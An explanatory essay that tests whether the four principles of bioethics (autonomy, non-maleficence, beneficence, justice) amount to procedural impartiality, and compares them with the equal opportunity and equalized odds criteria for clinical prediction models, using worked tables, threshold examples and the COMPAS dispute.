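# The Four Principles of Bioethics as a Template for Fairness Criteria in Clinical AI

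## The four principles, clinical prediction models and the claim that links them

Principlism is an approach to medical ethics based on four general principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. None always takes priority over the others. The ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the approach in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979 and still a standard text. Writers on artificial intelligence in medicine have since adopted it. *A survey on ethical digital twins in healthcare*, for instance, applies the four principles to digital twins (computer models that stand in for individual patients). Under justice, it recommends that developers address gaps in whose data the models learn from.

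In a separate field called algorithmic fairness, computer scientists try to state mathematically what it takes for a model to treat people fairly. Ahmad (October 2025) argues in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that the idea of fairness in Western bioethics matches two well-known criteria from this field, and that critics of Western bioethics have already shown what that idea leaves out.

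### The principles at the bedside

Respect for autonomy is the obligation to let people make decisions about their own care if they are capable of doing so. Trujillo (2021), in *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics*, gives the example of a patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions. The doctor may recommend a transfusion but may have to accept the patient's refusal, even if it leads to death.

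Non-maleficence is the obligation not to harm the patient. *Principles of Clinical Ethics and Their Application to Practice* (Varkey, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who forgoes a treatment near the end of life because its burdens are out of proportion to its benefits.

Beneficence is the obligation to act for the patient's good, as when a team rushes fluids into a patient in shock.

Justice is harder to summarize. Gillon (1994), in *Medical ethics*, calls it "fair adjudication between competing claims" and gives the example of a doctor who withholds antibiotics from smokers because they will not give up smoking. Gillon considers it unjust to ration care as a punishment in this way. Varkey raises the more everyday question of whether all outpatients should get appointments of the same length or whether those with complicated illnesses should get longer ones.

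All four principles are prima facie, a term from the philosopher W. D. Ross, meaning that each is binding unless a stronger moral consideration overrides it in the case at hand. Sometimes the override is obvious. The catheter that delivers the fluids may cause pain and swelling, but nobody thinks the team should have withheld the fluids for that reason. It is much harder to resolve the conflict between beneficence and respect for autonomy that arises when a competent patient refuses a ventilator that could save her life. The principles also depend on one another. Gillon points out that a mastectomy may be a net benefit to one woman with breast cancer and a net harm to another, for whom the loss to her identity outweighs even the prospect of a longer life. A doctor therefore cannot work out what beneficence requires without asking the patient.

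Gillon acknowledges that the four principles come with no method for choosing between them, and that this disappoints people who expect to feed the facts into a computer and get the answer. Beauchamp and Childress describe two ways of working through a conflict between principles, specification and balancing, but neither is a formula.

### Where they came from

The principles took shape after the scandal over a study in which US government researchers observed untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years and kept them from treatment long after penicillin became available. The National Research Act of 1974 created a national commission and told it to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on human subjects. The commission's Belmont Report, issued in 1978 and published in the Federal Register on 18 April 1979, names three principles: respect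 for persons, beneficence and justice.

Beauchamp drafted that report as the commission's staff philosopher while writing a textbook with Childress, his colleague at the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University. The book grew out of lectures on ethical theory that the two gave together on a short course for clinicians and policymakers. The programme presented them as opponents, with Beauchamp speaking for utilitarianism, which judges by consequences, and Childress for deontology, which starts from duties. Childress and Kahn recall in *In Memoriam* that the supposed opponents were coming to see how far their theories converged on a handful of principles.

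The textbook departs from the Belmont Report in two places. *Remembering Tom Beauchamp (1939-2025)*, from the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, reports that Beauchamp wanted the commission to adopt a principle of autonomy, but the commissioners preferred "respect for persons" because they expected the public to understand it better. Beauchamp objected that philosophers and lawyers had no agreed definition of a person. He also thought that people who cannot decide for themselves belong under beneficence, with the doctor as their caretaker. The textbook follows his view.

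The other change was to make non-maleficence a separate principle. The Belmont Report had treated "do not harm" as one of two rules of beneficence. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* reproduces the reasoning for the separation, which is that in ordinary moral talk the duty not to injure people is distinct from, and stricter than, the duty to help them.

The name "principlism" comes from Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, two critics of Beauchamp and Childress. Beauchamp died on 19 February 2025, and the ninth edition of the pair's book, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, appeared on 2 February 2026.

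### A score that selects patients for extra care

A clinical prediction model uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate something the clinician does not yet know. One common use is to select patients for extra help. For example, a health system might have a programme that gives people with complex needs more staff time than ordinary care allows. Because it cannot enrol everyone, it runs a model over its records to help decide whom to enrol.

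The inputs might be age, diagnoses, prescriptions and past hospital stays. The model combines them into a single number, the score. The health system picks a threshold and offers the programme to patients who score above it. To build the model, developers need records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. The outcome they train the model to predict is called the label.

Suppose a health system scores 1,000 patients and later finds out which of them needed the extra care. The numbers here are invented.

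| | Needed extra care | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Score below the threshold | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four quantities come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what goes on the bottom of the fraction.

- The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the need: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
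- The true positive rate is the share of patients with the need whom the score picks out: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of patients without the need whom the score picks out anyway: 90 out of 900, or 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of selected patients who really have the need: 80 out of 170, or about 47%.

A patient who is ill has most reason to care about the true positive rate, the chance that the score will identify someone who is ill. A nurse working down the list of selected patients will notice the positive predictive value, the share of them who are in need. A lower threshold misses fewer of the 100 patients in need but wrongly selects more of the 900 who are not, and a higher one does the reverse.

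The positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the model. Writing *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

positive predictive value = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

In a second group of 1,000 patients, 200 need the care and the two error rates are the same as before. The score now selects 160 patients who need the care and 80 who do not, so the positive predictive value is 67%, up from 47% in the first group. When base rates differ, the same model can therefore appear to serve two groups equally if judged by error rates but unequally if judged by positive predictive value.

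Everything in the table also depends on the label. The column headings refer to need, but health systems do not record need directly, so developers often use a stand-in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that used the cost of a patient's care as its label. Scores of this type affect millions of patients in the United States. Because Black patients have less access to care, health systems spend less on them, so a Black patient tended to be considerably sicker than a white patient with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

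With cost as the label, a very ill patient who rarely manages to see a doctor, and so costs little, is counted as a true negative, meaning a patient who scored below the threshold and did not need extra care. Because the table treats her as a correct prediction, no error rate computed from it will reveal the problem.

### Ahmad's claim

Ahmad's paper is about a more ambitious kind of model, the AI surrogate, which infers what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Doctors ordinarily ask a relative or someone the patient appointed. An AI surrogate would use medical records, clinical notes and perhaps the patient's digital footprint. No such system was in clinical use when the paper was published. Most of the paper's examples concern do-not-resuscitate orders, but the claim discussed here is general and appears in a survey of how different moral traditions understand fairness.

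Ahmad identifies Western bioethics with the four principles and writes that it "conceptualizes fairness primarily as procedural impartiality and respect for individual rights". Procedural impartiality means applying the same rules to everyone, regardless of who they are. On this view, the ideal surrogate is a neutral proxy who carries out the patient's own choices. Ahmad adds that this view "aligns with algorithmic fairness paradigms like equal opportunity or individual fairness", because these also stress consistent treatment across cases. Critics object that such frameworks neglect relationships and feeling. Care ethics and narrative medicine respond by "situating fairness in empathy and storytelling".

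The equal opportunity criterion requires a model to have the same true positive rate in every group. For example, if it identifies 80% of the white patients who need extra care, it must also identify 80% of the Black patients who need it. Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs for people who are similar in the ways relevant to the task. Care ethics is the view that attending and responding to particular people in relationships is basic to morality. Narrative medicine is clinical practice based on drawing out, interpreting and acting on patients' accounts of their illness.

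The word "procedural" could also be confusing, because elsewhere in the paper Ahmad uses "procedural fairness" in a different sense, to refer to whether families and clinicians can understand, contest and override a recommendation. A system that applies identical rules to every patient could still give nobody a way to appeal.

The passage is five sentences long. It cites the 2019 edition of Beauchamp and Childress's book for the account of bioethics and Rita Charon's book on narrative medicine for the correction, but doesn't name the critics it mentions in between. Ahmad seems to have meant it as a summary before moving on to other topics. The claim is still worth testing because, if it is true, a hospital that adopts the four principles as its ethics and checks its models against these two criteria might think it had two independent safeguards when both would miss the same problems.

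The claim runs together three questions, and they call for different evidence.

The texts give mixed support to this reading of principlism. Gillon's phrase "fair adjudication between competing claims" suggests a judge applying rules without favour. The Belmont Report, however, calls for "fair procedures and outcomes" in the selection of research subjects, and warns that unjust patterns can appear overall even when every individual researcher selects fairly. On individual rights, Trujillo quotes Beauchamp and Childress, who reject outright the charge of excessive individualism and say they have always allowed other moral considerations to override autonomy under certain conditions.

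Care ethics and narrative medicine could be right about what good care involves and still be wrong to treat it as part of fairness. A doctor who gives one patient an hour of close attention may be keeping six others waiting, and it is not clear that empathy for that patient helps her decide what she owes the others. The ninth edition of Beauchamp and Childress's book also has a section on care as a central virtue, so critics who say principlism leaves care out need to explain why that section is not enough.

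The objections carry over to a fairness criterion only where it has the feature that the critics object to, and a shared emphasis on consistency is not enough to show that it does. For example, applying a single threshold to every patient's cost-based score is an impartial procedure. With illness as the label, it could still violate the equal opportunity criterion by identifying a smaller share of ill Black patients than of other ill patients. An objection to impartial rules would then not apply to the criterion, but an objection about failing to listen to patients might, since a model can have equal true positive rates in every group without anyone having asked any patient what she wanted.

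## How principlism decides, and how far its idea of fairness is impartial procedure

Ahmad's phrase "procedural impartiality" could describe how a doctor or an ethics committee gets from four general principles to a decision about one patient. It could also describe what Beauchamp and Childress say about justice, meaning who should get what. An impartial procedure does not always lead to equal treatment, since an impartial committee might adopt a rule that favours the worst off. A biased committee might also treat everyone the same because that happens to suit its members.

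### From shared norms to a single decision

Principlism starts from what Beauchamp and Childress call the common morality, "the set of universal norms shared by all persons committed to morality". Smith, in *Principled effects*, gives "do not steal" and "nurture the young and dependent" as examples. Particular moralities, by contrast, bind only the members of a religion, a culture or a profession. The four principles are selected from the common morality.

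In *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, Annoni (2026) points out that the first three editions of Beauchamp and Childress's book never mention a common morality. They introduced the idea in the fourth edition, in 1994, adopting part of the theory of Bernard Gert, one of their most persistent critics. Gert held that philosophers could describe the common morality as a system and justify it, whereas Beauchamp and Childress treat it more as a fact about what people accept. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp traces its norms to social conventions and historical traditions rather than pure reason or natural law.

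The norms in the book may not be universal. Shea (2020), in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, summarizes an essay by Griffin Trotter, who accepts that a common morality exists but thinks it is very thin. Trotter argues that many of the norms Beauchamp and Childress derive from it are modern, liberal and popular mainly among Western intellectuals. Childress and Beauchamp (2021), in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, reply that critics who deny any common morality have misunderstood the framework. That reply does not address Trotter's objection, because he accepts a common morality and disputes only what they derive from it. However, Beauchamp and Childress concede part of his point. Pereira Sáez (2012), in *Principlism*, cites passages from the sixth edition in which they decline to claim the authority of the common morality for every level of their account.

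Because the principles are prima facie and have no fixed order, accepting all four does not settle a hard case. Smith notes that Beauchamp and Childress have always denied respect for autonomy any automatic priority, although many readers assume it comes first and Gillon has called it "first among equals". Beauchamp and Childress also reject the view that avoiding harm always comes before helping. In his chapter *The 'Four Principles' Approach to Health Care Ethics*, Beauchamp gives the example of blood donation, in which the needle slightly harms the donor but the blood saves somebody's life.

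#### Specification

Beauchamp and Childress make principles usable through specification, a method they take from the philosopher Henry Richardson. Specification makes a general principle more definite by adding who, what, when and under which conditions.

Suppose a child will die without a blood transfusion and the parents, who are Jehovah's Witnesses, refuse it. Doctors should respect parents' decisions about their children's treatment, but they should also protect a child from serious harm, and here the two norms conflict. Beauchamp's solution, which *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) reproduces, is to rewrite the norm about parents so that doctors must respect a parental refusal unless it amounts to abuse or neglect or violates a right of the child. Refusing a life-saving transfusion counts as a form of neglect, so the rewritten norm no longer protects the refusal. Only the duty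 to protect the child remains, and the doctors may give the transfusion.

Now suppose the child is stable and the transfusion would only bring her home a few days sooner. It would be odd to call that refusal neglect, so the parents' decision stands. The cases differ in how grave the harm is, how likely it is and how much the treatment would burden the child, and the single word "neglect" has to cover all of that. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* objects to specification for this reason. Whoever wrote the rule had to weigh these considerations, but the finished rule does not show the weighing. A doctor who looks it up learns the result without the reasons, and so has little guidance when the wording fits a new case badly.

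Richardson also requires that any action that satisfies the specified norm satisfy the original one. Beauchamp and Childress offer "follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. This rule may fail Richardson's requirement, because a patient can change her mind and then lose capacity before she updates the directive. A doctor who follows it would obey the rule but override what she wanted.

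Beauchamp and Childress warn that a specification "may be arbitrary, lack impartiality, or fail for other reasons". They therefore judge specifications partly by their impartiality, but they give no procedure for checking it.

#### Balancing

Sometimes no rewording removes the conflict, and the doctor has to decide which principle matters more in that case. Beauchamp and Childress call this balancing. In their example, a doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient's life is suddenly in danger and only she has the knowledge to help. She breaks the promise, and saving a life is a good enough reason to do so.

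To limit how much such judgments depend on intuition, the fourth edition sets five conditions on overriding a norm, which Tomlinson quotes in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*. Later editions add a sixth, on impartiality. In paraphrase, the conditions are:

1. There are better reasons for acting on the overriding norm than on the one it infringes.
2. The aim that justifies the infringement has a realistic prospect of success.
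3. No morally preferable alternative is available.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. The agent tries to minimize its bad effects.
6. The agent treats all affected parties impartially.

In the transfusion case, the doctors would need good grounds for expecting the blood to save the child, and they would have to rule out a bloodless treatment that works as well. They should override the parents only on this decision, leave the rest of the child's care to them, and tell the parents what they are doing and why. To be impartial, the doctors could not overrule these parents more readily than others because they find the religion foolish.

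Tomlinson argues that the original five conditions never weigh one norm against another. The first assumes that the weighing has already happened, and the rest compare courses of action by how much they infringe norms. If a better alternative exists, the conflict shrinks or disappears. If none exists, the doctor still has to decide which norm matters more, and the conditions don't help with that. Even the library example gives a reason for breaking the promise but doesn't explain why a life outweighs a promise. Nobody objects to that omission because everyone agrees about the case. In contested cases, Tomlinson finds, Beauchamp and Childress tend to give their verdict in a sentence. For example, when a patient asks not to hear the result of his HIV test, they judge that disclosure was justified "in light of the possible consequences".

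Tomlinson's most telling example is Larry McAfee, who depended on a ventilator after a road accident left him quadriplegic. He wanted to disconnect the ventilator and receive sedatives while he died. Beauchamp and Childress endorsed a Georgia court's finding that his right to refuse treatment outweighed the state's interest in preserving life. Yet in the next chapter of their book, they write that paternalism becomes easier to justify as the risk of irreversible harm grows. Tomlinson asks why this reasoning does not apply to McAfee and finds no answer in the book.

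McAfee later withdrew his demand, after disability organizations offered him real alternatives to the hospitals and institutions where he had been living. Anyone who had taken the third condition seriously would have looked for those alternatives first. The conditions can therefore be useful before the weighing starts, even if Tomlinson is right that people cannot use them to do the weighing.

Beauchamp and Childress accept that "some intuitive and subjective weightings are unavoidable", as they are wherever people must choose between competing goods. Beauchamp compares ethics with law, where conflicts between principles also require judgment, and says that using principles well depends on character and moral insight. In his *Foreword* to the volume that contains Beauchamp's chapter, Gillon recalls Kant's argument that judgment is unavoidable because a rule for choosing between conflicting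 rules could itself conflict with another rule, leading to an endless regress.

Kant's point shows that we must stop giving reasons somewhere, but not that we must stop as early as the one-sentence verdicts do. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* describes a more open way to balance. When parents refuse a safe treatment that would save their child, the doctor states that the harm is death, that the treatment carries little risk or burden, and that a smaller benefit or a heavier burden might have changed the answer. Other people can then dispute each step.

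In *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020), Shea argues that even this is incomplete, because specification and balancing both depend on a theory of what is good and bad for people, which principlism lacks. The transfusion case supports his argument. The parents may believe that a transfusion would do their child a harm worse than death. A doctor who considers death the greater harm may well be right, but she has taken a side on what is good for the child, and she can't determine which side to take just by treating all parties impartially.

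#### Reflective equilibrium

Tomlinson leaves Beauchamp and Childress one further reply, that a balancing judgment is justified by how well it fits with everything else they have good reason to believe. This approach, called reflective equilibrium, comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. It begins with considered judgments, the convictions people hold most confidently and least suspect of bias, such as the belief that racial discrimination is wrong. People then adjust their principles and judgments until the two support each other.

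Either the rule or the judgment about a case can be adjusted. Suppose a hospital specifies justice in intensive care as "first come, first served". The rule would put a patient who can safely wait ahead of one who will die tonight, so the hospital adds a clause about urgency. In other cases, people revise the judgment. In 1803 the British physician Thomas Percival thought it "a gross and unfeeling wrong" to tell a patient a truth that might kill him. Once doctors accepted that patients have a right to decide about their own care, they could no longer hold Percival's view unchanged.

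This kind of coherence narrows the options but does not always leave only one. Pereira Sáez quotes Beauchamp and Childress's admission in the sixth edition that the method does not guarantee a single justifiable specification. Two conscientious committees could meet every condition and still disagree about the McAfee case.

### What Beauchamp and Childress say about justice

Beauchamp describes justice as a group of principles, each of which needs specification. The one that almost every theory accepts is formal justice, the rule that equals be treated equally and unequals unequally. It requires treating people alike when they are alike in the relevant respects, but does not specify what those respects are. If the extra-care programme from the previous section has one place left, one patient may be the sickest, another may benefit most, and a third may have waited longest. The hospital can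 satisfy formal justice by applying any of these tests consistently. Choosing by surname would also satisfy it, though most people would reject that test because surnames are irrelevant to care.

A material principle of justice fills the gap by naming the property that should govern the distribution. Saghai's *Theorizing Justice in Health Research* lists the candidates in the Belmont Report: age, experience, merit, effort, deprivation, need and contribution to society. Everyday summaries often include one without identifying it. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* calls for fair treatment of people "with similar needs and in similar circumstances", which sounds like formal justice but already makes need the relevant property.

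Material principles come from theories of justice, and these theories conflict. A utilitarian would give the last available place to the patient who gains most from it. An egalitarian would look to need and equal access. A libertarian would ask whether people had obtained their care through free exchange, and might see nothing unjust in selling the place. Beauchamp and Childress think that each theory captures some of our convictions, and they draw on all of them without adopting any one. Spica (2013) reports that their failure to state a single material principle is among the most attacked features of their theory. Saghai holds that principles of justice cannot stand alone because their meaning and justification depend on a theory, which suggests why this feature draws criticism.

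Even so, Beauchamp and Childress commit themselves to more than formal justice. Under their fair-opportunity rule, people should not receive social benefits because of undeserved advantages, or be denied them because of undeserved disadvantages. A disadvantage is undeserved if the person is not responsible for it and had no fair chance to overcome it. People with such disadvantages should also get help to offset them. Suppose a clinic treats all its surgery patients alike by giving them the same printed instructions afterward. A patient who never had the chance to learn to read cannot use them. Under the rule, she has a claim to help the others do not need, such as a nurse's time.

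The rule has little in common with the equal opportunity criterion beyond the name. That criterion compares how often a model detects true cases in different groups and does not take into account whether anybody deserves their disadvantages.

The fair-opportunity rule has no obvious limit. Hardly anyone deserves to be ill, and a health system that tried to offset every undeserved illness in full would run out of money. Beauchamp and Childress therefore also defend a more limited, enforceable right to a decent minimum of health care, within an allocation system that uses both utilitarian and egalitarian standards. People have a claim to care up to that minimum whether or not they can pay, and the system may spend money beyond it where it does the most good.

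Other parts of their account concern groups. Beauchamp notes that many of the main disputes in health care ethics have been about special protection and aid for vulnerable and disadvantaged people, and that these disputes are hard to frame in terms of traditional theories of justice. One is whether researchers may keep recruiting from a group that has already served repeatedly as subjects, when everyone stands to gain from the results. He and Childress hold that research for the public good must draw on a broad range of people. The justice chapter in the ninth edition of their book has separate sections on fair opportunity and unfair discrimination, vulnerability and exploitation in research, the right to health care, and rationing.

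### Are the principles only a list of headings?

The fair-opportunity rule is little help if the principles have no definite content, since a hospital could read whatever it liked into the word "justice". Clouser and Gert made a charge of this kind in 1990, calling the principles "merely names of a collection of sometimes superficially related matters for consideration". They argued that when the utilitarian John Stuart Mill states a principle of utility, it is shorthand for a whole theory, which a reader in doubt can consult. In their view, Beauchamp and Childress took autonomy from Kant, beneficence from Mill and justice from Rawls but left the theories behind, so a doctor in doubt has no theory to consult.

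Clouser, Gert and Charles Culver later singled out justice as the worst case. In a passage that Annoni quotes, they write that it "does not even pretend to provide a guide to action". The principle requires concern for fair distribution without specifying what is fair.

Their alternative begins with moral rules such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive", which forbid causing harm and which everyone can obey towards everyone all the time. A person who wants to break a rule first describes the case in terms that any moral agent could understand. She then asks what would happen if everyone knew that people may break the rule in cases of that kind. A doctor who wants to hide a bad diagnosis to spare a patient distress would have to imagine every patient knowing that doctors may do this. A doctor's reassurance would then be worth much less. The exception is justified if all moral agents would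 accept it, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they would disagree, so this procedure does not settle every case either.

Beauchamp and Childress concede in the eighth edition that they have not built a general ethical theory, and that it is unreasonable to expect more than a scheme of classification from the principles until someone interprets and specifies them. But doctors already have moral convictions, professional codes and the law when they come to a case, and the principles help them to organize these.

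Annoni accepts this as an explanation of where the content comes from, but it does not explain what makes one specification legitimate and another not. If a hospital specifies justice to mean institutional efficiency, the principle gives its patients no clear ground for complaint. A doctor who decides to withhold information is both advocate and judge in her own case. Annoni argues that reflective equilibrium may not correct this, because the people doing the adjusting are mostly already inside the system and may just consolidate the views they share. Beauchamp and Childress require an impartial standpoint for specification, but according to Annoni they never define "impartial".

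Annoni also faults the critics, Gert and his colleagues. They classify most positive help as a moral ideal, encouraged but not required, because nobody can help everyone impartially. Beauchamp and Childress reply that Gert himself admits a duty to help when "a child collapses in your arms". Annoni adds that doctors have duties to their patients because of their role, and that these duties can't be derived from an account of common morality alone. He suggests keeping Gert's systematic account of morality as the base and using the four principles to spell out the profession's duties.

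The charge of emptiness goes too far when applied to justice. Beauchamp and Childress choose no single theory of justice, but they support an enforceable right to a decent minimum of care. Many libertarians reject that right because it makes people pay for care whether or not they agree to. The fair-opportunity rule also conflicts with any policy that distributes benefits by inherited advantage. These commitments rule out some arrangements, though they leave a great deal open, such as how much care is decent.

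### The case for and against "procedural impartiality"

The formal principle supports Ahmad's reading, since treating like cases alike is the core of what people usually mean by impartial procedure. The sixth condition on balancing also supports it. So does the appeal to universal norms, because the common morality is supposed to bind everyone regardless of culture or relationship. Beauchamp writes that principle-based theories "emphasize impartial moral obligations".

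Pereira Sáez reaches a procedural reading by another route. If the shared principles are thin and people can specify them in incompatible ways, principlism may mainly offer people who disagree an agreed way of arguing. She quotes Campbell, who describes its followers as "friendly strangers" with a shared commitment to "procedural values of moral reasoning and accountability". This plausibly explains why the approach has spread so widely. But it concerns how people with different moral views should reason together, and people who reason this way could still agree to treat patients very differently from one another.

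The first contrary evidence comes from the principles other than justice. Beauchamp and Childress distinguish harming from helping, as Dige (2019) reports in *Lessons of Reproductive Ethics for Principlism*. Rules against harm apply impartially, whatever one's relation to the possible victim. Rules of beneficence require positive action, and people may often apply them with partiality, depending on their relationship with the person they could help. A doctor may therefore do more for her own patients than for strangers. Respect for autonomy also takes more than applying a rule evenly, because a frightened patient needs more help with a decision than a calm one. Beauchamp says that it can require a professional to check that a patient has understood and to help allay fears that get in the way of a decision.

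The principle of justice provides the strongest evidence that principlism's idea of fairness goes beyond impartial procedure. If procedural impartiality means applying the same rules to everyone regardless of who they are, the clinic with the printed instructions was impartial. It was still unjust under the fair-opportunity rule, which takes into account who the patient is and why she cannot read. The decent minimum is a standard for what people end up with, so a health system could follow flawless procedures and still violate it by leaving some people with no care.

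Ahmad could answer that the fair-opportunity rule is still impartial because it is a general rule that anyone with an undeserved disadvantage can invoke. That is correct, but in that sense any policy that can be stated in general terms is impartial, including "give each patient as much attention as her situation calls for", which a care ethicist might happily accept. The claim distinguishes principlism from its critics' views only if impartiality is meant in the stricter sense, and the fair-opportunity rule is not impartial in that sense. Spica opens his study with the philosopher William Frankena's remark that treating people equally does not mean treating them identically, and Beauchamp and Childress take the same view in their account of justice.

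Some of principlism's most thorough critics complain of the opposite fault, which also counts against Ahmad's reading. Gert and his colleagues wanted an impartial procedure for settling conflicts and could not find one. Tomlinson found that the balancing rested on intuitions rather than reasons. Annoni calls the lack of any working standard of impartiality a structural defect. If principlism treated fairness primarily as impartial procedure, that procedure would presumably be more developed.

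Ahmad is therefore right that impartial procedure is part of principlism's idea of fairness, but the book does not support the word "primarily" in Ahmad's claim. Beauchamp and Childress require decision-makers to be impartial, and they accept formal justice as a minimum. But they do not think that treating everyone the same is enough, and they think it can be unjust when some people have undeserved disadvantages.

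A weaker version of the claim holds for how institutions use the principles. Because Beauchamp and Childress leave so much to specification, a hospital can announce that justice means the same rules for every patient and call this principlism, even though it leaves out the fair-opportunity rule. Nobody is responsible for checking, and a reader who knows only the names of the four principles could not notice the omission.

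## Equal opportunity: detecting the same share of true cases in every group

A model satisfies the equal opportunity criterion if, among the patients who really have the need, it selects the same share in every group. This criterion concerns results, whereas a hospital that takes justice to mean the same rules for every patient could consider one model with one threshold sufficient.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity because they found two simpler ideas inadequate. One was to withhold the sensitive attribute, such as race, from the model. This fails because other data reveal it, as a postcode can reveal race in a segregated city. The other was demographic parity, which requires a model to select the same share of each group. A lender could meet this requirement by accepting qualified applicants from one group and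 unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages matched. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever the groups differ in the share of people who qualify. That is a serious drawback in medicine, where many diseases are more common in some groups than others.

### The definition

Write *Y* for the true outcome, *Ŷ* for the model's prediction and *G* for the patient's group, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. For two groups *a* and *b*, equal opportunity requires

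Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *a*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *b*).

The vertical bar means "given that". Each side is the true positive rate in one group.

Hardt and colleagues had loans in mind, where *Y* = 1 means that a person would repay. The criterion requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. It places no requirement on people who would default. In the extra-care programme, *Y* = 1 means that a person needs the care. That need qualifies them for the programme, just as being someone who would repay qualifies a person for a loan.

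Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who do not have the need:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *a*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *b*).

The false positive rates must then match as well. This matters most when a false alarm does harm, for example by leading to an unnecessary biopsy rather than an unnecessary phone call from a nurse. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, point out that a treatment may help patients who have a disease and harm those who don't through its side effects, whereas using the usual error rates implicitly treats its value as the same for both kinds of patient. Their more general approach assigns a benefit or harm to each combination of decision and true condition, then compares the average for each group.

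### One threshold for each group

A hospital can enforce equal opportunity without changing the trained model by using a different score threshold for each group. In an invented example, a threshold of 50 finds 80% of the patients in need in one group but only 60% in a second. The hospital lowers the threshold to 42 for the second group and now finds 80% there too. A patient with a score of 45 then gets a place only if she belongs to the second group.

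Ahmad's claim that the criterion aligns with procedural impartiality is hard to reconcile with a threshold that depends on the patient's group. "Find 80% of the cases in every group" is a single rule for everyone, but it is impartial only in the loose sense that also covers the fair-opportunity rule. Unless the score detects cases equally well in both groups at one threshold, the hospital has to choose between using the same threshold for everyone and having the same true positive rate in both groups.

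Wilms and Heitz prove that the best available trade-offs between a decision-maker's goals and group fairness use group-specific thresholds, however developers build the system. In one of their examples, a system trained for fairness applied different thresholds to different groups without access to anyone's group membership. For some fairness measures, the best rule also has an upper limit, so it passes over the people most likely to have the condition in favour of people less likely to have it.

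Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because each threshold sets both error rates. Suppose the hospital has matched the true positive rates at 80%, but the false positive rate is 10% in the first group and 15% in the second, where the model is less accurate. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two thresholds. In the first group, say, a high threshold finds 65% of the cases with a false positive rate of 5%, and a low one finds 95% with a rate of 25%. The hospital selects everyone above the high threshold and tosses a coin to decide whether to select each patient between the two. It then finds 80% of the cases with a false positive rate of 15%, the same as in the second group.

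The first group now has more false alarms, and the second group has gained nothing. If each false alarm leads to a biopsy, the hospital is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalized odds forces a model to classify everyone as poorly as the group it classifies least accurately. They see an advantage in this, because the decision-maker bears the loss from less accurate predictions and so has a reason to collect better data on that group. In their example, based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, a lender who applied one threshold to every race would make 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalized odds. The incentive may be weaker in a hospital, where the burden of a less accurate model falls largely on patients and on the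 nurses who follow up false alarms. The company that could improve the model may not notice any loss.

### Two groups with different needs

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with 200 in need in A and 400 in B. The score has the same error rates in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In need (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| In need and selected | 160 | 320 |
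| In need but missed | 40 | 80 |
| Not in need but selected | 80 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 160 / 240 = 67% | 320 / 380 = 84% |

The score satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity. But a nurse working through the list will find that one in three selected patients from A did not need the programme, compared with about one in six from B. She might start to take selected patients from A less seriously, and the two groups would then receive unequal care despite having equal error rates.

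Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, trace this to an identity that holds in any group:

positive predictive value × share selected = true positive rate × base rate.

Both sides give the share of the group that is in need and selected, which is 16% in A and 32% in B. If the true positive rates are equal and the base rate is twice as high in B, the right-hand side is twice as large in B. The left-hand side must be too, so the two groups must differ in predictive value, in the share selected, or in both.

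Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, brings in the false positive rate. Her equation rearranges the earlier formula for positive predictive value (PPV), with *b* again for the base rate:

FPR = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR.

Suppose the hospital wants selected patients in both groups to be equally likely to be in need, and still wants to find 80% of the cases in each group. Matching A's predictive value of 67% would raise B's false positive rate from 10% to 27%, or from 60 false alarms to 160. Matching B's 84% would mean reducing A's false alarms from 80 to 30, which would take a more accurate score. Either way, the false positive rates would no longer be equal, so equal predictive value conflicts with equalized odds. Equal predictive value can coexist with equal opportunity alone, though perhaps only if the hospital deliberately adds false alarms.

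Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both findings were correct. In the Broward County, Florida, data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an imperfect score with equal predictive value could not also have had equal error rates.

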